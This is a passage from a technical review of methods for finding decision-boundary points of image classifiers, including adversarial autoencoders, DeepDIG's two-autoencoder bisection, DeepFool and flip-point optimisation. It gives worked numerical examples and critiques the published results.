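where K is the confidence margin. With K = 0, this term reaches zero when the target class ties with its strongest competitor, and it stays at zero beyond that point. In the example the loss would be (a + 2)² + c max(−a, 0), which has its minimum at exactly a = 0 for every weight c of 4 or more. The overshoot in the table therefore comes from the cross-entropy rather than from the autoencoder. An autoencoder trained with the Carlini–Wagner term could in principle use one large weight for all inputs, although it would have to learn exactly where the boundary lies for each of them.

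Each step of optimising an image takes a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, which adds computing time. According to *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), even single-step attacks typically need an extra backward pass per example, which can take up most of the computing time for large networks. A trained generator produces each image with one forward pass through itself and needs the classifier's gradients only during training.

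Giving both methods the same limit ε shows how much attack strength is lost for this speed. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *GENADA* for two-class time-series classifiers. They add ε tanh(G(x)) to the input, where G is the generator, so no point changes by more than ε. They train G through a fixed classifier to raise the probability of the opposite class. After training, they replace tanh with the sign function, so every point moves by the full ε. This produces a strong attack but ignores the distance to the boundary.

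Baronov and colleagues attacked three classifiers on each of three datasets. The single-pass generator flipped an average of 71 per cent of the predictions across the nine cases, compared with 48 per cent for a one-step gradient attack and 80 per cent for a ten-step one. The generator's figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of several architectures in each case. It beat the ten-step attack on two of the three classifiers for the dataset with the most training examples, 613, and on none for the dataset with only 50. A generator has to learn from examples how to change inputs it has never seen, while a per-image attack needs no training set.

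### What the bottleneck does to the output

An autoencoder reconstructs the whole image from a compressed code and loses any detail the code leaves out, whereas a per-image attack keeps the original image and adds a perturbation to it.

Suppose the code records that a stroke has an edge but not which of two neighbouring pixels the edge falls on. One of these pixels is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Guessing either value gives an average squared error of 0.5, while an output of 0.5 gives 0.25. Training therefore favours the grey value, and edges become blurred. Colours fade for the same reason. If the code doesn't distinguish a red car from a blue one, the output with the lowest squared error is a colour halfway between the two.

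Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, saw this smoothing in their autoencoders for photographs. They attribute it to the spatial detail lost when the network shrinks the image, which makes edges hard to recreate exactly. Their autoencoders also often left a plain sky nearly unchanged and put the adversarial changes around the edges of a dog's face, where the reconstruction error is already high and extra changes add little to it.

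When w is very large, the outputs can also become too similar to one another. The reconstruction error then hardly matters, so the autoencoder can lower its loss by producing nearly the same convincing member of the target class for every input. Walker found that the boundary points tended to bunch together when he set w too high, and bunched points cover only a small part of the boundary.

A bottleneck isn't the only cause of this. Baluja and Fischer also trained networks that add a perturbation to the original instead of redrawing it, and these learned to add nearly the same perturbation to every photograph. With "soccer ball" as the target, part of a faint soccer ball appeared in the same place each time. This casts doubt on the claim that such networks produce unusually diverse adversarial examples, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) repeats. Baluja and Fischer's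 diverse examples come from several networks with different architectures, so they don't show that any single network produces varied changes.

### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer's networks are an early version of the idea, trained with a loss that favors outputs closer to the boundary than cross-entropy does. To set the desired probabilities, Baluja and Fischer take the classifier's probabilities for the original image, change the target's value to 1.5 times the highest one, and rescale them all to sum to 1. For example, an image of a 3 might have probabilities of 0.97 for "3", 0.02 for "8" and 0.01 for "7". With 7 as the target, the desired probabilities are about 0.60 for "7", 0.40 for "3" and 0.01 for "8". The loss is the distance between these and the classifier's output for the generated image, plus β times the distance between the original and generated images.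 Going beyond 0.60 raises the loss, so training favors images just past the boundary, where the target leads by about 0.2. With a factor of 1 instead of 1.5, the top two desired probabilities would be equal.

Baluja and Fischer trained one autoencoder per target digit on MNIST and tried three architectures. In their loss, β multiplies the reconstruction term, so a smaller β pushes the output harder towards the target class. The classifier assigned the output to the target class in 62 to 69 per cent of cases at β = 0.01, 78 to 84 per cent at 0.005 and 89 to 96 per cent at 0.001, but the digits became harder to recognise as β fell. When the output was assigned to the target class, the original class ranked second more than 90 per cent of the time, as intended, but Baluja and Fischer don't report how close the two probabilities were.

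They also passed 1,000 images through all ten autoencoders separately, and only 283 reached every target. When they applied the ten in sequence, each to the previous one's output, 741 images fooled the classifier at every stage. The higher number is misleading because each stage erased more of the original digit and most images were unrecognisable by the end.

The changes were specific to the classifier used in training. That classifier assigned 82.5 per cent of one set of outputs to the target class, but four others, including one with the same architecture and different initial weights, assigned only 7.7 to 28.9 per cent to it. Training against three classifiers at once raised the rates on the two not used in training to 35 and 64 per cent. This matters less for finding boundary points than for an attack, because the aim is to study one particular network.

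### AE4DNN

In 2021, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues replaced the distance between probabilities with cross-entropy in a method they call AE4DNN (*An Autoencoder-based Method for Targeted Attack on Deep Neural Network Models*). They argue that cross-entropy makes the outputs depend less on the original image's probabilities and so works better on new images. It also gives a stronger gradient at the start of training. When the target's logit is 10 below the source's, raising it slightly lowers the cross-entropy by about the same amount, but changes the probabilities less than a ten-thousandth as much. The drawback is that AE4DNN pushes inputs toward points beyond the boundary, and only the reconstruction error counters this.

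The loss is 1 − β times the mean squared error over the d pixels, plus β times the cross-entropy, so a larger β pushes inputs harder toward the target class. Nguyen and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 1,000 MNIST images with 7 as the target and counted how many of its outputs for those images the classifier labeled 7. The second column below gives the equivalent cross-entropy weight when the squared errors are summed instead of averaged, w = βd/(1 − β).

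| β | Equivalent w | Successes out of 1,000 | Average distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.39 | 12 | 3.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.78 | 62 | 4.56 |
| 0.002 | 1.57 | 75 | 4.71 |
| 0.003 | 2.36 | 101 | 4.98 |
| 0.004 | 3.15 | 492 | 6.47 |
| 0.005 | 3.94 | 661 | 6.34 |
| 0.006 | 4.73 | 482 | 7.01 |

If pixels run from 0 to 1, as these distances suggest, a distance of 5 is equivalent to changing 25 pixels from black to white. The method is sensitive to the weight, as the jump from 101 to 492 successes shows, and the fall at 0.006 suggests that chance in training also affects the results.

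Nguyen and colleagues propose a rule for choosing β. Before training, they measure the average pixel error and the cross-entropy, then set the upper limit for β at the value that makes the two weighted terms equal. For MNIST this is about 0.015. The rule narrows the search, but the limit is three times the best value in the table, and even a β of 0.006 produced images they considered too noisy. The losses of an untrained autoencoder contain little information about the distance to the boundary.

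With β = 0.005, the trained autoencoder turned 67.7 per cent of new images into sevens, compared with 39 per cent for Baluja and Fischer's loss at a similar average distance. It processed 40,000 images in 6.3 seconds. For the original 1,000 images, training and generation together took about a minute, while two per-image methods, the Carlini–Wagner attack and L-BFGS, took about 30 minutes and about three minutes respectively. At those rates, 40,000 images would take 20 hours with Carlini–Wagner and two hours with L-BFGS.

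The comparison of image quality is less convincing. Nguyen and colleagues report distances of 13 to 15 for Carlini–Wagner, more than twice those of their autoencoder, even though that attack is designed to minimise the distance. He, Li and Song's untargeted attacks on MNIST, run at a margin of 0, changed images by only about 2. Targeted attacks need larger changes, but a sevenfold difference suggests a problem with the settings.

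### Optimising the code instead of the autoencoder

Later generators keep the two-part loss. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), for instance, combines one term that pulls an image's features towards those of a chosen image with another that limits the visible change. Other recent work leaves the autoencoder fixed and changes the code. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) traces this approach to DiffAttack, which adjusts the code inside a diffusion model, a generator that makes images by removing noise step by step.

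*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses the pretrained autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The attack encodes a photograph, adjusts its code over 150 steps to increase the classifier's loss on the correct class, and decodes the result. At each step it averages the loss over four randomly resized and cropped copies, so that the change still works after resizing and cropping. The gradient flows through the classifier and the decoder, as it does when training an adversarial autoencoder, but only the code changes.

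This again requires a separate optimisation for each image, which takes 38 seconds, compared with 0.53 seconds for the fastest pixel-based attack that Shaar and colleagues tested. But the resulting images transfer better to other classifiers. Those optimised against ResNet-50 fooled nine networks, including ResNet-50 itself, 89.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 83.4 per cent for the best competing attack. When the images were optimised against two other networks instead, the averages were 92.4 and 98.4 per cent.

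However, the competing attacks worked under a tighter constraint. Shaar and colleagues set a nominal limit of 16 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel, but their loss penalises larger changes without preventing them. The signal-to-noise ratio they report for ResNet-50, 22.26 decibels, corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20 steps, which is impossible if every pixel stays within 16. For most of the competing attacks, the figure is 11 to 14 steps. Varying the nominal limit from 4 to 32 steps hardly affected the success rate.

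Part of the change comes from the autoencoder itself, since encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack alters it by about 13 steps. The attacked images are also fairly easy to spot. In a test, eight participants judged 19 per cent of them to be unmodified, compared with 91.5 per cent of clean photographs.

The search keeps increasing the classifier's error, so its target lies well past the boundary. A search of the latent space can instead look for balanced confidence between two classes, as *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) does with a different kind of generator.

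## DeepDIG: two autoencoders followed by bisection

An adversarial autoencoder moves inputs across the decision boundary, and bisection needs one input on each side of it. In 2019, Karimi and colleagues combined the two in DeepDIG (Deep Decision boundary Instance Generation). Karimi and Derr published a conference version, *Decision Boundaries of Deep Neural Networks*, in 2022.

DeepDIG uses one autoencoder to alter an image so that the classifier assigns it to a different class, and a second to push the altered image back into the source class. It then bisects between the two autoencoders' outputs. Bisecting between the original image and the first autoencoder's output would be simpler, since the classifier already assigns those to different classes.

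### One image, from start to finish

In this example, the source class is 4, the target class is 9, and x is an image of a 4. We call the two networks the outward autoencoder and the return autoencoder.

1. Train the outward autoencoder on images of fours, using the two-part loss from the previous section with 9 as the target class.
2. Pass x through it to get x′.
3. Train the return autoencoder on the outward autoencoder's outputs, with 4 as the class to reach.
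4. Pass x′ through it to get x″.
5. If the classifier labels x′ as 9 and x″ as 4, bisect between them.

Write h for the return autoencoder. Its loss is

loss(x′) = ‖h(x′) − x′‖² − w log f_s(h(x′)).

The reconstruction term compares x″ with x′ rather than with x, so the return autoencoder only has to produce an image that resembles x′ and that the classifier labels a 4. It does not have to restore the original 4.

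The one-dimensional example from the previous section shows how this affects the endpoints. Suppose the classifier gives the target class probability σ(20a) at the point a, a curve 20 times as steep as before, and both autoencoders use a weight of 0.8. Starting from −2, the outward output a satisfies 2(a + 2) = 16(1 − σ(20a)), which gives a = 0.053. The return output b satisfies 2(0.053 − b) = 16σ(20b), which gives b = −0.176.

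| Point | Position | Target probability | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | −2 | below 10^−17 | source |
| Outward output | 0.053 | 0.74 | target |
| Return output | −0.176 | 0.03 | source |

The line between the two outputs is 0.23 units long, while the line from the original input to the outward output is 2.05 units long. The return output stays close to the outward one because it starts next to the boundary, and a steep classifier becomes confident within a short distance, after which the cross-entropy has little effect. The line shortens less with a flatter classifier. For the original classifier, σ(a), with a weight of 20, it shortens only from 2.90 units to 2.18.

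There is another reason for the return step when the inputs are real images. The outward autoencoder blurs its output, so the image loses sharpness as it changes class along the line from x to x′. Both x′ and x″ have passed through a bottleneck and are blurred, so more of the difference between them should relate to class. They also look alike, so their average looks like a single image instead of a double exposure.

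### Why a short line meets fewer third classes

A shorter line saves little computation. By the rule given earlier, guaranteeing a gap below 0.0001 takes 15 halvings for the line of 0.23 units and 18 for the line of 2.05 units. A shorter line helps because fewer searches stop at a third class.

Suppose b is a boundary point between the source and target classes, and no third class occurs within a distance r of b. If both endpoints of the search are within r of b, the line segment between them is too, because a ball is convex. Every midpoint therefore belongs to the source or the target class, and the search cannot fail.

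The size of r depends on how far the other classes trail at b. If the highest-scoring third class trails by 3 in logit, and that gap can shrink by at most 10 per unit of distance, then r is at least 0.3. A line 0.23 units long that passes through b fits inside that ball, but a line 2.05 units long is not guaranteed to avoid every third class.

The endpoints have to be close to each other. If each were only close to the boundary, they could be next to two distant parts of it with another class's region in between. Endpoints that are close to each other are also close to a boundary, since the prediction changes somewhere on the line between them, although that could still be a boundary with a third class.

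Each autoencoder's loss favors a high probability for one class at its output and small changes to the image, but has no term for the line between the two outputs. If a thin strip of a third class separates the source and target regions there, x′ and x″ can lie very close together on either side of the strip, and bisection will still fail.

### Running the procedure in both directions

Karimi and colleagues run the whole procedure from s to t and again from t to s. The two runs start from different images, so they tend to reach different parts of the same boundary.

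For instance, suppose the boundary in a plane is the vertical line through zero. The source examples lie two units to its left at heights between 0 and 1, and the target examples lie two units to its right at heights between 3 and 4. The smallest change that crosses the boundary is horizontal, so a search from the source examples finds boundary points at heights 0 to 1, and a search from the target examples finds them at heights 3 to 4. Searching only from the source side would miss the part of the boundary near the target examples. Neither search finds points between heights 1 and 3, because no examples lie at those heights.

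With fours and nines, one run alters fours until the classifier is undecided, and the other does the same with nines. Karimi and colleagues use such points to measure the boundary's complexity. Both runs matter because a sample from one side would describe only the part of the boundary that faces that class.

### The experiment

Karimi and colleagues tested DeepDIG on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). They used two networks and one pair of classes for each dataset, and set the weight to 0.8 and the tolerance to 0.0001.

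They compared it with two simpler ways of choosing endpoints for bisection. One pairs a random real image from the source class with a random real image from the target class. The other pairs real images whose embeddings are closest, on the assumption that images the network represents similarly are a better starting point. For three of the six networks, the table gives the percentage of pairs for which bisection reached the tolerance without meeting a third class.

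| Network | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Nearest pairs in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 98.66 | 79.33 | 86.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 70.60 | 12.06 | 13.62 |
| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 73.65 | 13.96 | 38.47 |

On MNIST, searches between random pairs already succeed four times in five. Two digits share a black background, and the network often still classifies their average as one of them. On CIFAR-10, the average of two unrelated photographs looks like neither. If the network assigned such a blend to one of the ten classes at random, its prediction would be the source or target class 20 per cent of the time, and some of those searches would still fail at a later midpoint. The CIFAR-10 success rate of 12 to 14 per cent is about what we would expect if the prediction for a blend had little to do with the two photographs in it.

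Choosing neighbours in the embedding helped a lot on GoogLeNet and hardly at all on ResNet. Bisection averages pixels, and two photographs with similar embeddings can have different compositions. A red car facing left and a white one facing right may be neighbours in the embedding, but their average still looks like two overlaid photographs. This explains why the gain can be small, but not why it differs so much between the two networks.

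DeepDIG's advantage on CIFAR-10 is large and fits the argument about short lines. But nearly three in ten of its searches there still failed, so a third class often lies between two outputs even when they were made to resemble each other.

### What the success rates leave out

The comparison includes only some of DeepDIG's failures. An image reaches the bisection stage only if the outward autoencoder moves it into the target class and the return autoencoder moves the result back. Images that fail at either step are not counted. The other two methods use real images that are already in the right classes, so they skip these steps and all their failures are counted.

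If each autoencoder succeeds on a share p of its inputs, the share of source images that become boundary points is p² times the figure in the table. DeepDIG would then do worse than the better of the two simpler methods if p were below 94 per cent for the MNIST network, 72 per cent for GoogLeNet and 44 per cent for ResNet.

The MNIST threshold is hard to meet. Nguyen and colleagues' autoencoder, described in the previous section, moved 67.7 per cent of new MNIST images into its target class. If each of DeepDIG's autoencoders had the same success rate, 45 per cent of source images would yield a boundary point, fewer than with random pairs. The autoencoders differ, so this isn't an estimate of DeepDIG's actual yield, but it does mean we can't conclude from the MNIST figures that DeepDIG gets more boundary points from a given set of images. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the same assumption gives a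 yield of 32 per cent, still well above the alternatives.

Yield per image may not be the right measure. A shortage of boundary points is no reason to use DeepDIG, because bisection between random pairs could produce many of them. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which makes 25 million possible pairs for any two classes. At a success rate of 12.06 per cent, bisecting those pairs could produce about three million boundary points. Each success would take around eight attempts of at most a few dozen classifications each, without training another model.

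A stronger reason to care about failures is that they bias the remaining boundary points, and this bias could be severe when 88 per cent of searches fail. Fewer of DeepDIG's searches fail during bisection, but the images its autoencoders fail on may also be unusual, perhaps because they lie far from the other class.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the return autoencoder, because DeepDIG's endpoints differ from pairs of real images in being closer together, blurred, and derived from the same original. Bisecting between x and x′ would separate these effects and need half as many autoencoders. In the one-dimensional example, the return step shortens the line to a ninth of its length with a steep classifier but only by a quarter with a flat one, so its contribution could well vary between networks.

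### The probability gap cannot rank the methods

Karimi and colleagues also report the average probability gap of the points that each method finds. A small average is not evidence of quality, because every method in the comparison uses the same bisection, which returns a point only when its gap is below 0.0001, however poor the image is.

The rule even determines roughly what the average should be. Near the crossing, take the logit difference to be changing at a steady rate, and measure distances so that a gap equal to the tolerance corresponds to one unit. Let q be the distance from the midpoint to either end of the bracket at the last halving the search can need. It lies between 1 and 2. If crossings are equally likely at every position, a share 1/q of the searches have already stopped at an earlier midpoint, with distances spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining searches stop at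 this midpoint, with distances between 0 and q − 1. The average gap, as a fraction of the tolerance, is therefore

(1 + (q − 1)²) / (2q).

This is 0.5 at q = 1, falls to 0.41 at q = 1.41, and returns to 0.5 at q = 2. Its average over slopes is 0.44. With a tolerance of 0.0001, any method that ends in this bisection should therefore have an average gap of about 0.00004, whether its endpoints are images of cats and dogs or two patterns of noise.

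Three of the averages printed for the simpler methods are near 0.0004. They can't be correct, because the numbers being averaged are all below 0.0001. The exponent was probably misprinted, since the rule produces averages near 0.00004. All three methods get equally close to the boundary, at least in probability, although the printed figures suggest that DeepDIG gets closer than the simpler methods.

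### Whether the images look real

The stronger claim for DeepDIG is that its boundary points resemble real data, but the evidence is weak because Karimi and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye. On the greyscale datasets, the generated images look clearly more realistic than blends of two unrelated images. On CIFAR-10, they lost their colours.

DeepDIG passes each image through two bottlenecks in succession, and either can lose colour. Bisection then searches only the line between x′ and x″, so if both are nearly grey, the boundary point is too.

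This counts against DeepDIG because Karimi and colleagues themselves argue that the boundary matters mainly near the training data. A network trained on colour photographs has been trained on few washed-out ones, so its boundary among such images may reveal little about its behaviour on ordinary photographs.

The loss of detail could also cause some of the class changes. One could test this by training an autoencoder on reconstruction alone, passing the original photographs through it and counting how many predictions change. If many do, blurring accounts for part of the adversarial term's apparent effect. Realism is harder to measure directly, but people could label the boundary images without knowing which method made them, and one could also compare how far each method's images are from the nearest training image.

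*Finding Patterns in Ambiguity* (Gomes, 2024) groups DeepDIG with two later generators of low-confidence images, GASTeN and AmbiGuess, and notes that many of the examples such generators produce are noisy. This is a general observation, not a test of DeepDIG, but such noise doesn't affect the probability gap, so checking the gap alone would not reveal it.

The experiment is also narrow. Ten classes form 45 pairs, but Karimi and colleagues tried only one pair per dataset. Some pairs, such as handwritten 4s and 9s, are much harder to separate than others, and the third class most likely to interfere also varies by pair. The MNIST images and networks are small, and the two CIFAR-10 designs date from 2014 and 2015. The reported success rates therefore don't show how DeepDIG would do on a large modern classifier with high-resolution photographs.

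### Walker's reproduction

Walker reports on a personal web page about his reproduction that DeepDIG did find inputs on the boundary between the classes for some simple datasets. The weight he found hard to set is really two weights, one for each autoencoder, and the autoencoders' behaviour was sensitive to them.

Walker wants the weight as low as possible, to keep the boundary points close to the original inputs. But if it is too low, the outward autoencoder doesn't change the predicted class and the later stages work less well. If it is too high, the boundary points bunch together.

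The one-dimensional example reproduces only half of this, the sharp lower limit on the weight. With a steepness of 20 and an input at −2, any weight below 0.4 leaves the outward output in the source class. Above that limit, the choice of weight matters much less. Raising it from 0.8 to 8 lengthens the line between the two outputs only from 0.23 to 0.44 units. The example leaves out the bunching, which occurs because one network handles all the inputs and can give many of them nearly the same output. The lines between such outputs all cross the boundary at nearly the same place.

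Bunching is hard to notice from the probability gaps and success rate that DeepDIG produces. Identical boundary points can all have a tiny probability gap, and they can raise the success rate because the line that yields them avoids third classes every time. Bunching becomes a problem when someone uses the points to describe the boundary. Any small patch of a smooth surface looks flat, so a sample from a single patch makes a winding boundary appear straight.

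Walker saw this with his own measure, boundary divergence, which uses the cosines of the angles between vectors that connect randomly chosen boundary points. Along a straight boundary in the plane, every cosine is 1 or −1, while a winding boundary gives many values near zero. The measure is one minus the average cosine, so a higher value should mean a more complicated boundary. The signs have to be ignored, or the positive and negative values would cancel. Boundary divergence ranked Walker's simple boundaries as expected when the weight was well chosen, while the complexity measure that Karimi and colleagues propose stayed around 0.5. With too high a weight, boundary divergence made the boundaries look straighter than they were.

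Boundary divergence would need changes to work on images. An MNIST boundary has 783 dimensions, and two random directions within a flat surface of that many dimensions are almost perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. A perfectly flat boundary would therefore get almost the highest possible score. But the warning about the weight doesn't depend on this measure. Anyone who uses DeepDIG should check how far apart its boundary points are, as well as how small their gaps are.

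### Cost, and what later researchers kept

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* describes DeepDIG as computationally demanding because it requires training an autoencoder for each pair of classes and each model. The full procedure actually needs four per pair, an outward and a return autoencoder for each direction, so a ten-class problem with 45 pairs needs 180. Each autoencoder works only for the classifier used in its training, so comparing the boundaries of 100 such networks would require training 18,000 autoencoders, and probably tuning the weights for many of them. *U-DEEPDIG* (Berk, Jaszewski and colleagues, 2022) proposes a version intended to scale better.

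In *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022) also bisect between pairs of adversarial examples, following Karimi and colleagues, but they make the examples with ordinary attacks instead of autoencoders. They use the boundary points to judge how far to trust feature attributions, which explain a single prediction by scoring the importance of each feature. In their example, two patients have similar cholesterol levels and sodium intakes and get the same diagnosis, but the boundary near them is so convoluted that cholesterol is scored as the most important feature for one patient and sodium for the other.

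Their remedy is to treat an explanation as informative about a neighbouring input only if the boundary nearby is simple. For two boundary points m and m′, they measure the length d of the shortest path between them that stays on the boundary, and define the similarity

k(m, m′) = exp(−λd),

where λ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the boundary is flat and the points are one unit apart, then d = 1, and with λ = 1 the similarity is 0.37. If the boundary winds so much that the path is two units long, the similarity drops to 0.14.

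Most inputs are not on the boundary, so Hill and colleagues define the similarity of two inputs x and x′ as an average over sampled boundary points m, each weighted by exp(−ρ‖x − m‖²) or by the same expression with x′ in place of x. These similarities go into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unknown values from known ones and gives a variance for each prediction. With a single known explanation, no noise, and similarities scaled so that every input has a similarity of 1 with itself, the variance is 1 − k², where k is the similarity between the explained input and the new one. If both inputs are on the boundary and ρ is large enough that only the boundary at those inputs counts, the variance is 0.86 in the flat example and 0.98 in the winding one, where the known explanation provides almost no information about the new input.

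This use depends heavily on which boundary points are sampled. With ρ = 1, a boundary point one unit from x gets about 20 times the weight of one two units away. If the search misses the nearby stretch of boundary, the estimate rests on points that have little to do with x, and the problem would not show up in their probability gaps. Bunched points are also a problem, because the paths between them are short, which would make the explanations look more dependable than they are.

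Lee and colleagues also work without autoencoders when they test networks they have split into components. They use projected gradient descent to create inputs with changed labels, refine these inputs by bisection and add them to the original data.

Their bisection keeps any half whose ends have different predictions, so it can continue if it meets a third class, although the final pair may then straddle a different boundary from the one at the start. This suits them because each of their components compares one class with the strongest of all the others. DeepDIG's stricter rule is useful only for finding the boundary between two particular classes.

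Per-image attacks are usually the better choice for finding a few thousand boundary points from each of several networks, even though they take more computation per image. DeepDIG's autoencoders make more sense for generating a very large number of points from one fixed classifier and one pair of classes, provided that someone has tuned the weights and checked that the points don't cluster together.

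## Optimising for the nearest boundary point

Bisection finds where a chosen line crosses the decision boundary, so the distance from the input to that crossing depends on the line. Someone who wants to know how small a change could alter a prediction needs the boundary point nearest to the input. Finding that point is an optimisation problem because the search has to consider every direction.

### Why a solver gives only an upper bound

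Let x be an input that the classifier assigns to class s, and let t be a target class. The task is to find the input x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖, subject to f_s(x′) = f_t(x′) and f_k(x′) ≤ f_s(x′) for every other class k.

For images, each pixel must also stay within its permitted range. *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* solves this problem once per target class, which gives nine boundary points for an MNIST image. The distance to the nearest of these points is the image's distance to the decision boundary as a whole.

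The first condition can also be written as z_s = z_t, and logits are easier for a solver to work with. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for class s is the gradient of the logit difference, z_s − z_t, multiplied by −f_t. At a difference of 10, f_t is 0.000045. Above a difference of about 17, a 32-bit program rounds f_s to 1 and may compute a loss gradient of exactly zero, even though the logits still have a nonzero gradient. This could explain some of the vanishing gradients that Burfitt and colleagues saw far from the boundary, since they measured the gradient of the loss.

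Finding the nearest boundary point is hard because the problem is nonconvex. In a convex problem, the midpoint of any two permitted points is also permitted, and a solution that no small move can improve is the best overall. Curved boundaries don't meet the midpoint condition. For example, the midpoint of two points on a circle is inside the circle, not on it.

Suppose x is at the origin of a plane, and the target region has two parts: everything to the right of a vertical line 3 units away, and a disc of radius 0.5 centred 2 units to the left. The nearest boundary point is on the disc, 1.5 units away. If the logit difference falls towards the right, a solver that follows the slope will end up on the line, and no small move along the line will bring it closer to x. Any boundary point a solver finds gives only an upper bound on the true distance, so this result shows that the distance is at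 most 3 but can't rule out a shorter one.

If the line from a candidate boundary point to x isn't perpendicular to the boundary, the candidate isn't the nearest point, because moving it along the boundary would shorten the line. This assumes that no pixel limit or third class blocks this move. The point at distance 3 also passes this test, so passing doesn't prove that a candidate is the nearest point.

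### The linear formula and DeepFool

With a flat boundary, the problem has an exact solution, the same one that gives distances in the space of embeddings. In a linear classifier, each logit is z_k = w_k · x + b_k, where w_k is a vector of weights and b_k is a constant. Write w for w_s − w_t. The logit difference falls fastest when x moves directly against w, and it then falls by ‖w‖ per unit of distance. It has to fall by z_s − z_t to reach zero, so

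distance = |z_s − z_t| / ‖w_s − w_t‖,

and the nearest point is x − ((z_s − z_t) / ‖w‖²) w. If w = (3, 4) and the logit difference is 10, the distance is 10/5 = 2 and the move is (−1.2, −1.6).

With several target classes, the distance to the boundary is the smallest of these ratios. The nearest class is not always the one with the second-highest logit. For example, if another class trails by 6 and its weight difference has length 2, it is 3 units away, which is further than the class that trails by 10.

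DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, proposed for deep networks, treats the network as linear near the current point, takes the linear step, and repeats. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) writes out the procedure:

1. At the current point, compute every logit and its gradient with respect to the input.
2. For each class other than the original, divide the logit difference by the length of the difference between the two gradients.
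3. Choose the class with the smallest ratio and take the linear step towards it, with the gradient difference in place of w.
4. Stop if the predicted class has changed. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Suppose the logit difference along a line is 10 exp(−a) − 1, which starts at 9 and reaches zero at a = 2.30. The slope at a = 0 is −10, so the first step goes only to 0.90. The next three reach 1.65, 2.13 and 2.29. Because the logit difference flattens as it falls, the steps keep shrinking and never cross the boundary. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists a setting that guards against such vanishing updates and a limit on the number of iterations.

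If the logit difference steepens instead, DeepFool overshoots. With 10 − exp(a), the crossing is again at 2.30, but the slope at the start is only −1. The first step goes to 9, where the class has changed, so the search stops there, almost four times as far from the start as the crossing. Bisecting between the original input and DeepFool's result would find the crossing at 2.30.

In more than one dimension, error also arises because each step takes the shortest route from the current point rather than from x, so the final point may fail the perpendicular test. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) accordingly describes DeepFool as a heuristic that is effective in practice but not guaranteed to find the smallest change. The CleverHans report adds that DeepFool can't aim at a chosen class. The formula would allow it if one fixed t in step 3 instead of taking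 the smallest ratio, but a step towards t might then land in a third class.

### Flip points on ships and planes

In 2019, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary solved the nearest-point problem with general-purpose optimisation software and used the results to test shortcuts like the linear formula. They trained a network with 12 hidden layers to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10. Its inputs were 200 of the 4,096 wavelet coefficients that describe each image as a sum of patterns at different scales. The network classified 84.05 per cent of the test images correctly.

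Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used solvers from three packages and one of their own, with the image itself as a good starting point. The solvers almost always reached the same boundary point, but for fewer than 5 per cent of images, the interior-point methods found a closer one. They take this agreement as a sign that they usually found the nearest point. It is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because solvers that start in the same place can all end in the same local minimum. *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* reports that finding each point took less than a second on a 2017 laptop for its image datasets.

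The first shortcut they tested applied the linear formula once, at the original image. For images within 0.01 of the boundary, it gave about half the distance that the solvers found. For more distant images, its estimate was too small, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more. When the estimate is 20 times too small, the score difference falls 20 times as fast at the image as it does on average between the image and the boundary point.

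The factor of 2 is odd because, on a smooth network, the linear estimate should become exact as the image approaches the boundary. It could arise if the network bends sharply even within 0.01 units, or if the formula mixes two different measures of the gap between classes. With two classes, f_s − ½ is half of f_s − f_t, so dividing f_s − ½ by the gradient of f_s − f_t gives half the right distance. If that happened here, the larger factors should also be halved, but the estimate would still be ten times too small for some images.

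The gradient's direction was much more useful than its length. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched for the boundary along that direction, and the distance they found was on average 1.06 times the distance to the nearest boundary point. For 7 per cent of the images, however, the line left the set of valid images before it reached the boundary.

They still call the direction unreliable, because it often differed from the direction of the nearest point by a large angle, especially for distant images. But an error in the angle adds little to the distance. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), a line at an angle θ to the perpendicular meets a flat boundary at the shortest distance divided by cos θ. An angle of 19 degrees therefore lengthens the distance by only 6 per cent. The gradient direction may be good enough for measuring distance but mislead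 someone who wants to know which features would change the decision.

They also compared their search with a common attack that minimises the loss for the wrong class within a fixed distance of the image, here 0.5. For one image, the attack stopped at a distance of 0.494, while the nearest boundary point they had found was at 0.178. The two directions differed by 12.7 degrees. If the boundary were flat, the attack's line would have crossed it at 0.182, so nearly all of the excess distance came from continuing past the boundary, which bisection would correct. For another image, the nearest boundary point was at 2.14, so an attack limited to 0.5 would fail, and we could conclude only that the distance is probably more than 0.5.

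Yousefzadeh and O'Leary drew straight lines between all pairs of correctly classified ships in the test set. 89 per cent of the lines stayed inside the "ship" region. The other 11 per cent left it, which could not happen if the boundary were flat. Each ship was joined to at least 220 others by lines that stayed inside, and chains of these lines connected every pair. They conclude that the region is star-shaped, meaning that at least one point in it can be joined to every other by a straight line that stays inside, but their evidence shows only that the ships they tested are connected.

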